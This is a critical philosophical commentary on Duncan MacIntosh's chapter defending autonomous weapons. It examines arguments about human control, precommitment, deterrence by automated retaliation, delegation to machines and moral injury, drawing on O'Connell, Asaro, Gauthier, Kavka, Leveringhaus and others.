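# Duncan MacIntosh's "Fire and Forget": A Moral Defence of Autonomous Weapons

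## What the chapter asks and what it assumes

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have argued for well over a decade about whether anyone may use such weapons to kill people. A common objection is that a human must decide at the moment of killing. MacIntosh (2021) rejects that objection in *Fire and Forget*, arguing that a commander is sometimes right to launch a weapon and let it kill with nobody deciding at the last moment, and that in some cases this is morally better than keeping a person in charge to the end. MacIntosh also describes cases that call for a human to choose each target carefully.

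Duncan MacIntosh is a philosophy professor who works mainly on rational choice and ethics. MacIntosh's Dalhousie University page lists decision theory, metaethics and the philosophy of war among the research topics. MacIntosh also edited the book in which the chapter appeared, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Oxford University Press, 2021), with Jai Galliott and Jens David Ohlin.

The chapter comes first in the book's opening part, "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons". The editors thought the public had heard only one side of the argument about killer robots and wanted to restore some balance, though they also included a chapter of humanitarian arguments for arms control. Quotations from MacIntosh's chapter follow the penultimate draft on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers.

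### One conference paper, three descendants

MacIntosh wrote *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (2014) for a conference on autonomous weapons that the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law hosted in November of that year. This long paper defended the automation of war and of law together. MacIntosh later split it up. The opening part grew into a 2016 article. The list of cases for using AWS and the reply to the charge that death by machine is undignified became the chapter. The replies to three political worries (that AWS will destabilise democracy, make killing too easy and make fights unfair) went into a manuscript that was still unpublished when the book came out.

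The chapter keeps much of the 2014 wording, so its reasoning is several years older than the publication date suggests. MacIntosh added a good deal on commanders who delegate decisions and left out a case for using AWS to remove dictators.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, starts from the idea that law and morality consist largely of people disciplining themselves to follow rules, and programmed machines follow rules anyway. He argues that the humans who administer law are biased, weak-willed and easily tired, while engineers can design machines without those failings. He concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to formulate, administer and enforce as much of the law as possible, including the law of war.

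A reader can accept the chapter's cases without wanting robot judges, but the two texts share the premise that the quality of a decision matters more than the kind of thing that makes it.

### Weapons, loops and the laws of war

The definition of an AWS given above is close to one that the United States Department of Defense adopted in 2012, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human supervises it and can override it. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, uses a narrower definition, which covers only systems that can target and use lethal force with no direct human supervision or involvement in the decision. A missile battery that fires by itself while an officer watches, ready to override it, is autonomous under the Department's definition but probably not under Asaro's.

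MacIntosh offers no comparable definition and classes every AWS as a "fire-and-forget" weapon, one that its user leaves to finish its task after launch. MacIntosh's examples range from bullets, hand grenades and landmines to sophisticated robots. A bullet cannot be called back, but the shooter has already chosen its victim. A defence of AWS therefore has to justify both the absence of a recall and the machine's choice of target, and an argument for the first does not automatically support the second.

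Writers on the subject describe the human role by its relation to a "loop" of decisions. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack before the machine can kill. A human *on* the loop can veto an attack, but the machine will kill unless someone stops it. A human *out of* the loop does neither. MacIntosh argues against requiring either of the first two arrangements everywhere, and points out that even a veto has a drawback, because the machine must slow down to give the operator time to use it.

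MacIntosh also draws on three principles from international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Distinction (MacIntosh writes "distinctness") concerns who may be a target. Necessity allows violence only in pursuit of important military objectives. Proportionality forbids violence that is excessive for the value of the objective; in the law itself, the comparison is between the expected incidental harm to civilians and the expected military advantage.

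MacIntosh states the principle of distinction more weakly than the law does. The chapter gives it as the rule that "combatants should be targeted before civilians", which sets an order of priority. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, one of the provisions Asaro points to, prohibits making civilians the object of attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An order of priority would let an attacker target civilians once no combatants were left. MacIntosh surely does not intend this, and goes on to speak more generally of separating people who are liable to be harmed (those whom it is permissible or obligatory to harm) from people whom one must protect. But the looser wording is compatible with weighing outcomes against each other, which is the method MacIntosh then uses.

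### The demand for a human decision

MacIntosh responds mainly to two opponents. The first is Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at the University of Notre Dame. In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), O'Connell proposes a treaty requiring a human being to make the decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". O'Connell gives two reasons. The first is that killing is lawful only as a narrow exception, when it is truly necessary, and judging that it is necessary takes a conscience. The second is that courts hold people responsible for killings partly by looking at their state of mind, which a computer does not have in the relevant sense. This second reason is meant to hold however far technology advances. Even if scientists built a machine that reproduced human conscience, O'Connell would not let it make the decision, because nobody could hold it to account.

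Defenders of AWS often reply that humans are never really absent, since humans write the programs. O'Connell answers that a person who programmed a weapon months or years before it killed anyone was not meaningfully involved in that killing.

The proposal is flexible. O'Connell would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, at least over a state's own territory or the high seas, and would ask for less deliberation about a squadron of attacking drones than about a single enemy soldier. But the rule might also apply to existing weapons, requiring states to refit intercontinental missiles so that someone could abort them in flight. O'Connell concedes that existing law supports the rule only by inference and analogy, and therefore calls for a treaty.

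Nine years later, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), O'Connell restated the view and put more weight on the unpredictability of programs that learn, which are "black boxes" whose decisions even their makers cannot foresee. O'Connell imagines a weapon sent against Islamic State fighters that instead attacks Iranian protesters, because the Iranian government's data describe them in much the same terms. O'Connell also endorses the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's four conditions for meaningful human control, and grants that they amount to a ban. The operator must understand the situation of the particular attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to deliberate, and keep the power to suspend or abort the attack.

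Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In the 2012 article, he argues that distinction, necessity and proportionality presuppose human judgment. He derives a duty from this and from the human rights to life and due process: not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged that use legitimate "in each and every case".

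MacIntosh takes up an argument about public morality from a later chapter by Asaro, published in 2016. It relies on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. In the version that Human Rights Watch quotes from the 1977 protocol, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Asaro holds that humanitarian law must respect public morality even before it is written into a treaty, that public morality expects meaningful human control of weapons, and that states should therefore make this expectation explicit law. The first step is the contested one, because lawyers read the clause both narrowly and broadly, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) explains. On the narrow reading, it is a reminder that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies. Asaro needs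 the broad reading, on which public conscience is itself a source of law.

Asaro also suspects that human dignity requires a human killer, an objection to which MacIntosh devotes the second half of the chapter.

### From human control to moral control

MacIntosh grants that both positions are initially plausible but complains that they "have not been argued for in depth". That is a little harsh, given O'Connell's pages on conscience and accountability. In a brief counter-argument, MacIntosh asks us to imagine a choice between a morally bad human, who would kill someone who does not deserve it, and a morally good robot, which would kill only someone who does. MacIntosh expects everyone to pick the robot. If so, human control is not what we care about most. MacIntosh replaces it with "meaningful moral control", on which what matters about an event is "that it be the right thing to happen",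 whoever or whatever causes it.

The idea first appears in a footnote to the 2016 article. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had asked whether there is enough human control in an army where a machine serves as general and human soldiers carry out its orders, perhaps almost robotically. MacIntosh thought it mattered more whether morality had enough control, and added that it might well have more than under a human general.

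The choice between the bad human and the good robot is an effective counterexample to the rule that a human decision is always better, whatever the human decides. Anyone who holds that rule has to explain why the innocent person should die. But O'Connell and Asaro could prefer the robot in that pairing and still hold that something of value is missing when a machine decides, just as someone may prefer an honest dictator to a corrupt parliament without giving up on self-government. The pairing also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a good human, or an ordinary one with better training and instruments. Asaro asks for this and wants research money to go into improving the ethical performance of human decision-makers.

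The word "control" raises a harder difficulty. If a faulty weapon veers off course and happens to hit only a murderer, the result is right, but nobody would say that morality controlled the weapon. So moral control has to mean something like reliability, where the way the system works leads it to do the right thing across the range of situations it is likely to meet. Somebody then has to find out whether a given weapon is reliable in this sense. MacIntosh's example stipulates that the robot is good, but much of the actual dispute is about who could know that, and how. O'Connell's point about black boxes is that nobody can know it at present. Asaro raised a version of the problem in 2012, pointing out that Article 36 of the same protocol obliges states to review the legality of new weapons and that it is unclear how anyone could test an AWS well enough for it to pass such a review.

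MacIntosh partly answers this in the 2016 article. He argues that although fallible people will design the machines, they can do so with time to think, away from the pressures of battle, while colleagues check the work and outside groups look for bias. The machine doesn't have to be perfect, since we accept fallible judges and soldiers; it has to do the job at least as well as they do. This is reasonable, and it makes the standard much easier to meet. But he is describing good engineering practice, and a careful design process can still produce a weapon that behaves unexpectedly in a place its designers never considered.

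MacIntosh has strong support on the human side of the comparison. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons measure them against a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, feels no rage or panic and acts as intended. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Heller also thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do, but the evidence about human weakness does not establish that forecast.

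Even if the forecast comes true, better compliance would not end the argument, since Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to AWS even on the assumption that the weapons follow the rules for the conduct of hostilities better than humans do. Their objection bears less directly on MacIntosh's example than it may seem to. The chapter's good robot kills only those who deserve it, a moral standard far more demanding than legality, and a weapon that merely complied with the rules would not meet it. MacIntosh had already written in 2016 that a machine that obeyed the law whatever the circumstances would have failed to understand what law is.

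### Three questions and an ideal commander

MacIntosh next divides the demand for a human decision into three questions about a weapon that has followed its program and is about to kill: whether anyone should review the decision, whether it should be reversed if someone does, and whether a person or the weapon itself should do the reviewing and reversing. MacIntosh uses "reconsideration" for both reviewing and reversing, but they are different, since an officer can review a strike and let it proceed.

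O'Connell's rule requires that a fresh decision be made every time and that a human make it. It does not require that the human ever call off the attack. Someone could accept either requirement without the other, holding that there should always be a check but that a person need not make it, or that a person must make any check but that some situations should have none. MacIntosh lists thirteen kinds of case, lettered a to m, largely to show that another look by a human can have serious drawbacks. This is meant to answer the natural objection that another look has no drawbacks and could prevent a terrible mistake.

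All the cases assume the same sort of decision-maker. She is rational, her goals are "all-things-considered morally approvable", and she acts on the best information available when she activates the weapon. She considers whether it is likely to respect the laws of war and to spare those whom she must protect. Then she chooses the act with the highest *moral expected utility*, the sum of the moral values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that act:

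MEU(A) = P(o₁ | A) × V(o₁) + P(o₂ | A) × V(o₂) + …

Here A is the act, each o is a possible outcome, P is its probability if she does A, and V is its moral value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander wants to stop a rocket crew from firing on a town. A weapon that needs no approval has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the crew, worth +100, and a 10 per cent chance of killing a family instead, worth −200. Its moral expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. A second weapon waits for a human to approve the shot. It never hits the family, but because of the delay it stops the crew only 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise the rockets fly, which has a value of 0. The second weapon's moral expected utility is therefore 60, so she should use the first.

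If the first weapon's chance of killing the family rises from 10 to 15 per cent, its score drops to 55, and she should choose the one that waits. The break-even point is a little over 13 per cent. The formula can include doubt about whether the robot is good as a probability. But a difference of a few percentage points can reverse the result, and nobody can confidently estimate the probability that precisely for a new weapon in an unfamiliar place.

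The values in this calculation are also open to dispute. However much weight MacIntosh gives to the death of the family, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. O'Connell rejects this kind of trade-off, arguing in the 2023 essay that the fundamental rules on force are permanent norms that no military advantage can dilute. Someone who agrees with O'Connell will not accept the result of the calculation, even if the probabilities are accurate.

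MacIntosh also assumes an ideal commander, who has approvable goals and a clear view of the odds when she launches the weapon. Real commanders are as prone to bias and fatigue at that moment as at any other. Heller complained that the critics idealise the human at the trigger in much the same way. The assumption is reasonable for MacIntosh's own question, because asking what a good and rational person would do is a sensible way to find out whether an act can ever be right. But O'Connell and Asaro want a treaty, which has to cover careless and cruel commanders too.

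## When a decision to kill should not be reopened

After the commander has launched her weapon, she may still have time to call it off. In six of the thirteen cases, MacIntosh argues that she was right to decide beforehand not to. These cases rest on *precommitment*, which means binding oneself now to do something later that one may not want to do by then. A drinker who hands a friend the car keys at the start of a party precommits to not driving home.

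### Three reasons to hold to a plan

In a planning scenario (case a), the commander expects to see the situation most clearly just before she launches. Afterwards the fog of war may confuse her, or she may feel a temptation that she has already decided to resist. If she later has doubts, she reminds herself that she was better placed to think when she made the plan.

In case b, an act has dreadful short-term effects, but its long-term effects are good enough to outweigh them. MacIntosh's example is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, on the traditional account that it saved more lives than it took. He notes that many people now reject this account, and he takes no side. Anyone would feel horror as the planes approached, but someone who accepted the account should not have radioed them to turn back.

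Resolute choice (case c) is stranger, because the commander expects no good to come from letting the weapon finish its task. She threatens to use it unless the enemy meets some demand, and the threat works only if the enemy can predict that she will not relent. If the enemy refuses anyway, she launches, because she judges an action by the strategy it belongs to, and this strategy was the best she could have adopted.

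Case b is a weaker argument against reviewing the decision than it seems. If the long-term benefits outweigh the horror, an officer who calmly reviews the decision will reach the same answer and let the planes fly on. A review does damage only if horror is likely to distort the officer's judgement, and then case b depends on the same assumption as case a, that people judged better before the launch. The bombers also had human crews and chosen targets, so the example is relevant only to recall. And the bombs fell on cities full of civilians, whom the principle of distinction protects regardless of any later benefit.

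MacIntosh says that a disposition to reconsider would have lower moral expected utility in these cases "by hypothesis". This shows that such cases are possible, but not how often a commander is in one or whether she could tell that she was.

### What counts as a reason to recall

MacIntosh holds that the commander may be obliged to abort if she learns after launch that the facts differ from what she believed. She has grounds to reconsider, for example, if she finds that many more people will die than she predicted. But she should not reconsider merely because she feels the compassion she expected to feel, since she already took it into account when she decided.

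In practice, squeamishness can be hard to distinguish from a response to new facts. An officer watching a screen may find herself unable to go on because one of the figures looks too small to be a soldier, before she has put that thought into words. If she dismisses the feeling as the squeamishness she expected, she ignores the first sign that the figure may not be a soldier.

MacIntosh finds a deeper worry in Nussbaum's *Equity and Mercy* (1993). Acting can teach us something about morality as well as about the facts. Someone plans to kill a person in the name of justice, can't go through with it, and concludes that justice called for mercy. The planner was not wrong about the number of deaths, but now has a different sense of how bad any death is. If a robot carries out the plan, the planner loses the chance to learn this.

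MacIntosh accepts that people can learn morally from some acts, and says that for those we should keep the weapon recallable or build one that can learn and abort its own attack. But a person who already knows the horror of killing may have no reason to expect a new lesson. He argues that the mere possibility of one isn't enough to keep a decision open, because every decision carries that possibility and nobody could ever act. He adds that people can learn afterwards, by surveying the scene, studying film and interviewing witnesses and relatives. He thinks this order is better when a commander would be too squeamish to do her duty if she had to confront the killing before the mission was over.

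The point about bare possibility is sound, but learning afterwards is a poor substitute. If the relatives' testimony persuades the commander that she should have shown mercy, she can show it to others in future but not to the person already killed. The reply also requires her to know in advance that she has nothing to learn, and people who are wrong about the morality of a killing are often quite sure they are right.

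Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives mercy a more practical role. Soldiers have often declined to fire on an enemy, even under orders. An AWS will fire once it identifies a target that fits its program, so removing people from the moment of attack makes it impossible to revise the decision to kill. An enemy combatant has no right to be spared, but pity or mercy can still make sparing him the better choice, particularly when his only fault is being in the wrong place.

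Leveringhaus does not treat this as decisive. Modern weapons already make mercy difficult, as when NATO pilots bombed Serbia from 15,000 feet, although each pilot still had to decide whether to release the bombs. And since sparing the combatant is not strictly a duty, saving enough lives could justify giving up the chance to do it. Leveringhaus puts the burden of proving that AWS would save that many lives on their defenders. MacIntosh could agree, and have the commander count lost opportunities for mercy against using AWS. They would still disagree about the soldier who lowers his rifle. Under MacIntosh's rule, the soldier's compassion gives the commander no reason to stop if she foresaw it, whereas for Leveringhaus it may be what a decent person should act on.

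### Weapons that cannot be called back

Some weapons, such as guns, give no chance to reconsider after firing (case d), so a rule that required reconsideration at the point of impact would forbid them. O'Connell's rule would not, because the shooter decides only an instant before the bullet arrives. MacIntosh replies in effect that the difference between a weapon that strikes after seconds and one that strikes after years is "merely one of degree". But by his own reasoning the degree matters a great deal, because the longer a weapon takes to arrive, the more likely the facts are to change before it does.

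The more interesting version of case d is a weapon that engineers could make recallable but should not. A recall order has to travel by radio or something like it, and an enemy who can reach the same receiver may be able to take over the weapon. The trade-off comes to this:

wrongful strikes stopped by the link > right strikes stopped by the link + risk of hijacking

Each term stands for an expected moral value, and the recall link is worth having only if the inequality holds. Suppose that over a thousand launches, operators would use the link to stop 20 wrongful strikes and 15 right ones, and the enemy would hijack 10 weapons. These numbers are invented, and I count every error as equally bad. The link would then prevent 20 errors and cause 25, so it would do more harm than good. If better encryption cut the hijackings to 2, the link would cause only 17 errors and do more good than harm.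 So case d gives no general reason to leave out a recall link, because the link's value depends on the quality of the encryption and on how well the operators judge.

Leaving out the link also creates a tension with the recall rule. New facts are supposed to oblige the commander to reconsider, but if she learns them after launching an unrecallable weapon, she can't call it back. MacIntosh calls the question of recall moot in case d, though he adds that if the weapon is slow, she may have a duty to warn the target. A weapon that can abort its own attack could respond to anything its sensors detect, such as a school bus entering the area, but not to a ceasefire signed in a distant capital. Leveringhaus asks how anyone could regain control of an autonomous submarine at an undisclosed place in the high seas once the fighting has stopped, and thinks nobody has yet given a satisfactory answer.

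### A threat that is worth making and not worth keeping

Resolute choice is easier to assess with an example, in which the numbers are illustrative and harm means harm to everyone. A state that makes no threat expects its rival to attack with probability 0.5. If the state instead sets up a system that retaliates automatically, an attack becomes far less likely but would lead to far more harm.

| Policy | Chance of attack | Harm if attacked | Expected loss |
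|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Automatic threat | 0.01 | 1,100 | 11 |

The threat is clearly the better policy, and would remain so as long as it brought the chance of attack below about 4.5 per cent. If the attack comes anyway, the total harm is 1,100 with retaliation and 100 without it. A leader who cares only about reducing harm then has good reason not to carry out the threat, despite having had good reason to make it.

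The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that the leader should carry out her threat, and the chapter cites his work as the classic treatment. On this view, an action is rational if it was rational to form the intention behind it. So if the threat was the best choice given what she knew when she made it, she should follow through. A leader who could not reason this way could not make the threat sincerely, and if her rival could see through a bluff, she would face an expected loss of 50.

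Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew this defence for the worst kind of threat. When a threat fails, the leader learns that it wasn't her best course of action, as she had believed. Gauthier now held that she should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. A farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest, and gets help first, passes this test because harvesting together is better than harvesting alone. The leader fails it because she would lose 1,100 by keeping her commitment, but only 100 if she were attacked without having made a threat. Gauthier allowed that a general policy of threatening can be worthwhile despite an occasional failure, as when a firm always punishes competitors who cut prices. But no policy's benefits could outweigh a catastrophe, so a rational agent "cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic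 threat".

The chapter does not mention this retraction, though MacIntosh states the objection that motivates it. The strategy was meant to deter and failed, so it is unclear why the leader should still act on it. She might want to protect her credibility in future conflicts, but there are unlikely to be any after a nuclear war.

### Changing what the leader wants

MacIntosh's own solution is that adopting the strategy changes the person who adopts it. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, agrees that nobody can rationally intend to act against her own desires. But a leader who wants as little harm as possible can see that this desire stops her from making a threat that would reduce harm. She therefore has reason to replace it with a desire for as little harm as possible except for harm she inflicts in carrying out a threat she had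 to make. She can then sincerely intend to retaliate, and if the attack comes, she will want to do so.

This deals with a difficulty that MacIntosh (1991) raised against Gauthier in *Retaliation Rationalized*. If the leader's desires stay the same, the reasoning that led her to adopt the threat gives her reason to drop it once it has had whatever effect it can have on the enemy. The enemy can foresee this and will not believe her. Once her desires have changed, she has no motive to change them back. The commitment lapses if she learns that no threat could have made this enemy less likely to attack. As with the recall rule, she is released if she was mistaken about the facts, but not because of horror she had foreseen.

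MacIntosh also argues that the alternatives contradict themselves. He considers any theory that has a fixed aim, such as minimising harm, and forbids intending to act against that aim. Suppose the leader could visit a hypnotist who would give her a real intention to retaliate. Under the theory, she must go because going would reduce expected harm, but she must not go because she would come away with a forbidden intention. MacIntosh concludes that no aim can permanently bind a rational person.

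David Lewis had offered a simpler solution decades earlier, in reply to Gauthier. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, holds that forming the intention is right and carrying it out is wrong, and that these judgements are consistent because they concern different acts on different days. Someone who accepts this can consistently send the leader to the hypnotist and say that she should not retaliate. Lewis also considers the suggestion that she could implant a desire to retaliate, so that retaliation would be rational when the time came. He replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because she would satisfy one desire while acting against her desires as a whole.

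MacIntosh replies that the new desire is a narrow exception and that the leader need not become "a total monster". But she presumably cared about harm because of what it does to people, and the people who would die in the retaliation are no different from anyone else, so Lewis seems to have the better argument. The 2013 solution also fits poorly with the chapter, which assumes a commander whose goals are morally approvable. In the 2013 article, the leader who has changed her desires no longer counts the pointless deaths of millions as a reason to hold back. MacIntosh thinks it unfair to call her monstrous, since she would also have been monstrous had she done nothing to prevent the attack. That may be a good reason not to blame her, but it is hardly a reason to leave her in control of the weapon after the attack.

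### Letting a machine keep the threat

Kavka (1978) had set out the moral side of the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by truly intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong. Kavka argues that forming the intention can still be right, contrary to the common belief that intending to do what one knows is wrong is always wrong. He also argues that a rational and good person could not form the intention, since she would see conclusive reasons against retaliating. She would have to corrupt herself first to protect her country, and she might be right to try.

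Kroon (1996) disputes that last step in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, defending the view that a fully rational person can make such a threat even though carrying it out would be irrational. If so, she can make the threat without changing her desires or corrupting her character.

Kavka also mentions that a leader could avoid self-corruption by passing control of the retaliation to a machine. MacIntosh's doomsday machine (case h) is such a machine, and its great virtue is that nobody can recall it. He suggests that even if a free person could not rightly carry out the threat, she may be right to arrange for a machine to do it. He gives his reasoning in the 2013 article, where he describes a device that will retaliate on the leader's behalf, perhaps an exoskeleton that she cannot take off and that will force her finger onto the button. The movement of her finger is then not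 her action, so only her decision to put on the exoskeleton has to be rational.

This is persuasive as a point about rationality but too broad as a moral principle. A man who may not kill his business partner may not hire an assassin or use a robot to do it either. The doomsday machine can be justified because its owner installs it to prevent a terrible wrong and has strong evidence that it will never fire. The machine makes the threat believable, but the retaliation would still be just as wrong.

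Kavka's argument, unlike MacIntosh's, covers only threats whose harm is roughly equal to or smaller than the harm they are meant to prevent. It does not cover a threat to destroy a country over a border raid. It also does not cover the illustrative threat above, because retaliation adds 1,000 in harm to the 100 caused by the attack.

The article and the chapter also differ on how the device should work. The 2013 version must not retaliate if it turns out that no threat could have deterred the attacker, but the weapons in case h "activate on provocation no matter what". To meet the 2013 condition, a machine would need either a person who could stop it or the ability to work out, perhaps within minutes, why the enemy attacked.

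### The risk of an unprovoked launch

Case i concerns weapons so destructive that any use would violate the laws of war. MacIntosh thinks it may be permissible to threaten to use them if the threat is likely to do great good and makes their use "fantastically unlikely". The weapon must also be extremely unlikely to go off by accident or through corruption or human error. He suggests putting it under the control of an enormously sophisticated artificial intelligence, because the decision might be too complex and too fast for people, and because people might abuse the weapon.

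The illustration shows how demanding this condition is. The automatic threat reduces the expected loss from 50 to 11, a gain of 39. If an unprovoked launch would cause a loss of 1,000, the gain disappears once the probability of such a launch over the system's whole life reaches about 3.9 per cent. For a system that lasts thirty years, that is a risk of about 0.13 per cent a year, or one unprovoked launch in roughly 750 years.

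More recent work on automated launch considers the other side of the calculation, deterrence. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that automated launch systems could make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human agency, although they do not completely eliminate human choice. The paper hypothesises that people facing an automated threat will think a launch more likely if their side crosses the red line, feel more threatened, be readier to back down and be less willing to support nuclear disarmament. This last effect would be a drawback missing from the illustration, and it could grow if the rival automated its own arsenal in response, since each machine might then mistake the other's error for an attack.

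None of these hypotheses bears on whether an AI could meet the safety condition in case i. The threat is credible because nobody can easily stop the machine, but this also makes a false alarm more dangerous. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so engineers have no real example on which to test whether a machine would recognise one. They would have to use simulations and past false alarms to show that the machine would fail less than once in several centuries.

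## Handing the decision to a machine, and who answers for it

In the cases so far, the commander had reason not to reconsider her decision. Often she does have reason to keep it open, because the enemy may surrender or a family may walk into view. Even then, by MacIntosh's standard of moral control, a human need not keep watch as long as the machine decides correctly. Six further cases give reasons to hand the killing to a machine, which would either do the job better or spare people something.

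### Precision and speed

In precision cases (case k), a weapon is better than a person at distinguishing people who are liable to be harmed from everyone else. The setting can make this easy, as with MacIntosh's imagined weapon that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on its radar, giving priority to large, fast, close objects that do not answer a civilian identification signal. The weapon's design can also help, for example by including metal detectors that show who is carrying a gun. In speed cases (case l), a weapon that paused for approval before each attack would kill fewer of the people it should kill and spare fewer of those it should spare.

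Both precision examples are too easy. An airliner with a broken transponder could have every feature on the carrier's list. A metal detector would react to a shepherd with an old rifle, or to a soldier about to lay down his weapon. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, similarly object that target recognition software in general sorts people by measurable features, but whether someone is liable to be killed depends on much more, especially in a city or among insurgents.

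Human soldiers set a low standard, though. A study that Renic and Schwarz cite attributes close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which 7 per cent of marines and 4 per cent of soldiers admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. A machine would not get angry, but it could still misidentify people.

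Recent wars offer better evidence for speed and efficiency than for precision in MacIntosh's sense. Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. One reason is that jamming no longer stops a drone that can steer itself. But a person usually still picks the target, and the figures don't measure whether that choice was right.

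That difference matters for the strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and nobody has shown that the system acted alone, so Minab is not a test of an AWS. But if the reports are right, it illustrates a problem that better aim and faster processing would not solve, since a weapon can hit its intended building and still kill the wrong people.

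Wood argues that if autonomous weapons become as good as their defenders hope, they will have little need to kill. A soldier often shoots because waiting could get him killed, whereas a robot can move closer, take fire and make sure first. Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Wood concludes that lethal autonomous weapons would be immoral and illegal, and defends non-lethal ones.

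This works best against the robot with the metal detector, which might be able to disarm people. It does little against the carrier's guns, since there is no gentle way to stop an attacking jet. MacIntosh also stipulates that the enemies in case k "need killing", which assumes away Wood's question. If they need killing only because they are dangerous, a machine that could make them harmless would remove the need to kill them.

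### What a commander delegates

A person can leave the loop to different degrees. She may decide that someone has to die and let a machine carry out her decision, or she may let the machine decide whether anyone has to die. MacIntosh imagines, for the more extreme case, a program so sophisticated that it is in effect a morally autonomous agent.

The line between carrying out a decision and making one is less clear than this suggests. A commander who decides that "someone" must die, and leaves the machine to work out who, has handed over much of the decision. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* describes a more limited delegation. From the late 1970s the US Navy had a mine called Captor, which launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. But sounding like a Soviet submarine is no reason to be sunk unless a conflict justifies it. Officers had to judge whether one did, and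 to choose waters where the mine was unlikely to hit anyone else.

MacIntosh defends delegating the decision to a machine by comparing it with the chain of command. Commanders routinely leave life-and-death decisions to subordinates who have their own criteria for when to kill, so the commanders can't say in advance who will die, how, or when. If that is acceptable, a commander who relies on a machine has not necessarily abdicated her responsibility, contrary to O'Connell's charge.

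The analogy shows that a commander may delegate a killing without knowing who the victim will be, but it is less helpful in explaining why she may trust the one who chooses the victim. An officer who loses contact with her soldiers expects them to work out what she would have wanted, and Schieman points out that nobody could have trusted Captor to do that. A human subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order, or stand trial for obeying it, so the commander shares responsibility with someone. If she delegates to a machine that cannot take any blame, either she and the other people involved must bear all of it or some of it disappears.

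### Sparing the killer's conscience

Case e gives a reason to delegate even if a human would choose equally well. In it, some people must die to save many others, but whoever kills them will be left with crippling post-traumatic stress, or so coarsened that she is more likely to do evil later. MacIntosh thinks it better that an AWS do the killing. He adds that some people in the loop already have no real power, because their instructions settle every decision, yet they still carry the guilt. Commanders benefit too. They can escape moral fatigue only if someone or something else makes the detailed decisions about whom to kill, and a machine with no conscience would not be harmed by making them.

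The chapter refers readers to a conference paper, *PTSD Weaponized; a Theory of Moral Injury* (MacIntosh, 2015), for more on this idea, but MacIntosh is much less confident about it there. *Moral injury* is lasting psychological damage from doing, witnessing or suffering what one takes to be a moral wrong. MacIntosh considers preventing it by "moral offloading" onto AWS, but points out that someone must still program the weapons and order them into battle, and may feel guilty for doing so. He also suggests that killing from a safe distance may be harder to live with because it feels unnecessary, and that too much insulation could keep decision-makers from understanding what their decisions mean. He says an army could perhaps shield some commanders and leave others fully exposed.

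In the same paper, MacIntosh observes that soldiers can feel suicidal guilt over killings that were justified or accidental. This is a deeper problem for case e, because if people feel guilty without being at fault, reducing their responsibility for a killing may do little to reduce their guilt.

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, gives some reasons to expect the guilt to remain. Alexander suggests that operators may become morally "enmeshed" with their machines. Bomb-disposal crews in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for them and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them. Alexander also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels terrible anyway. An operator whose weapon kills the wrong person may feel much the same. Losing the decision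 could itself be harmful. Alexander quotes Jai Galliott, one of MacIntosh's co-editors, who suggests that operators may suffer moral injury if a system prevents them from overseeing a killing in line with their own values.

This is theory, because nobody has yet collected data on people who operate AWS. The closest evidence Alexander found is about drone crews. One study found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between drone crews and pilots of crewed aircraft, while other studies found higher rates among drone crews. These findings suggest that distance alone does not protect people. They don't show whether handing the decision to a machine would, because drone crews still decide when to fire.

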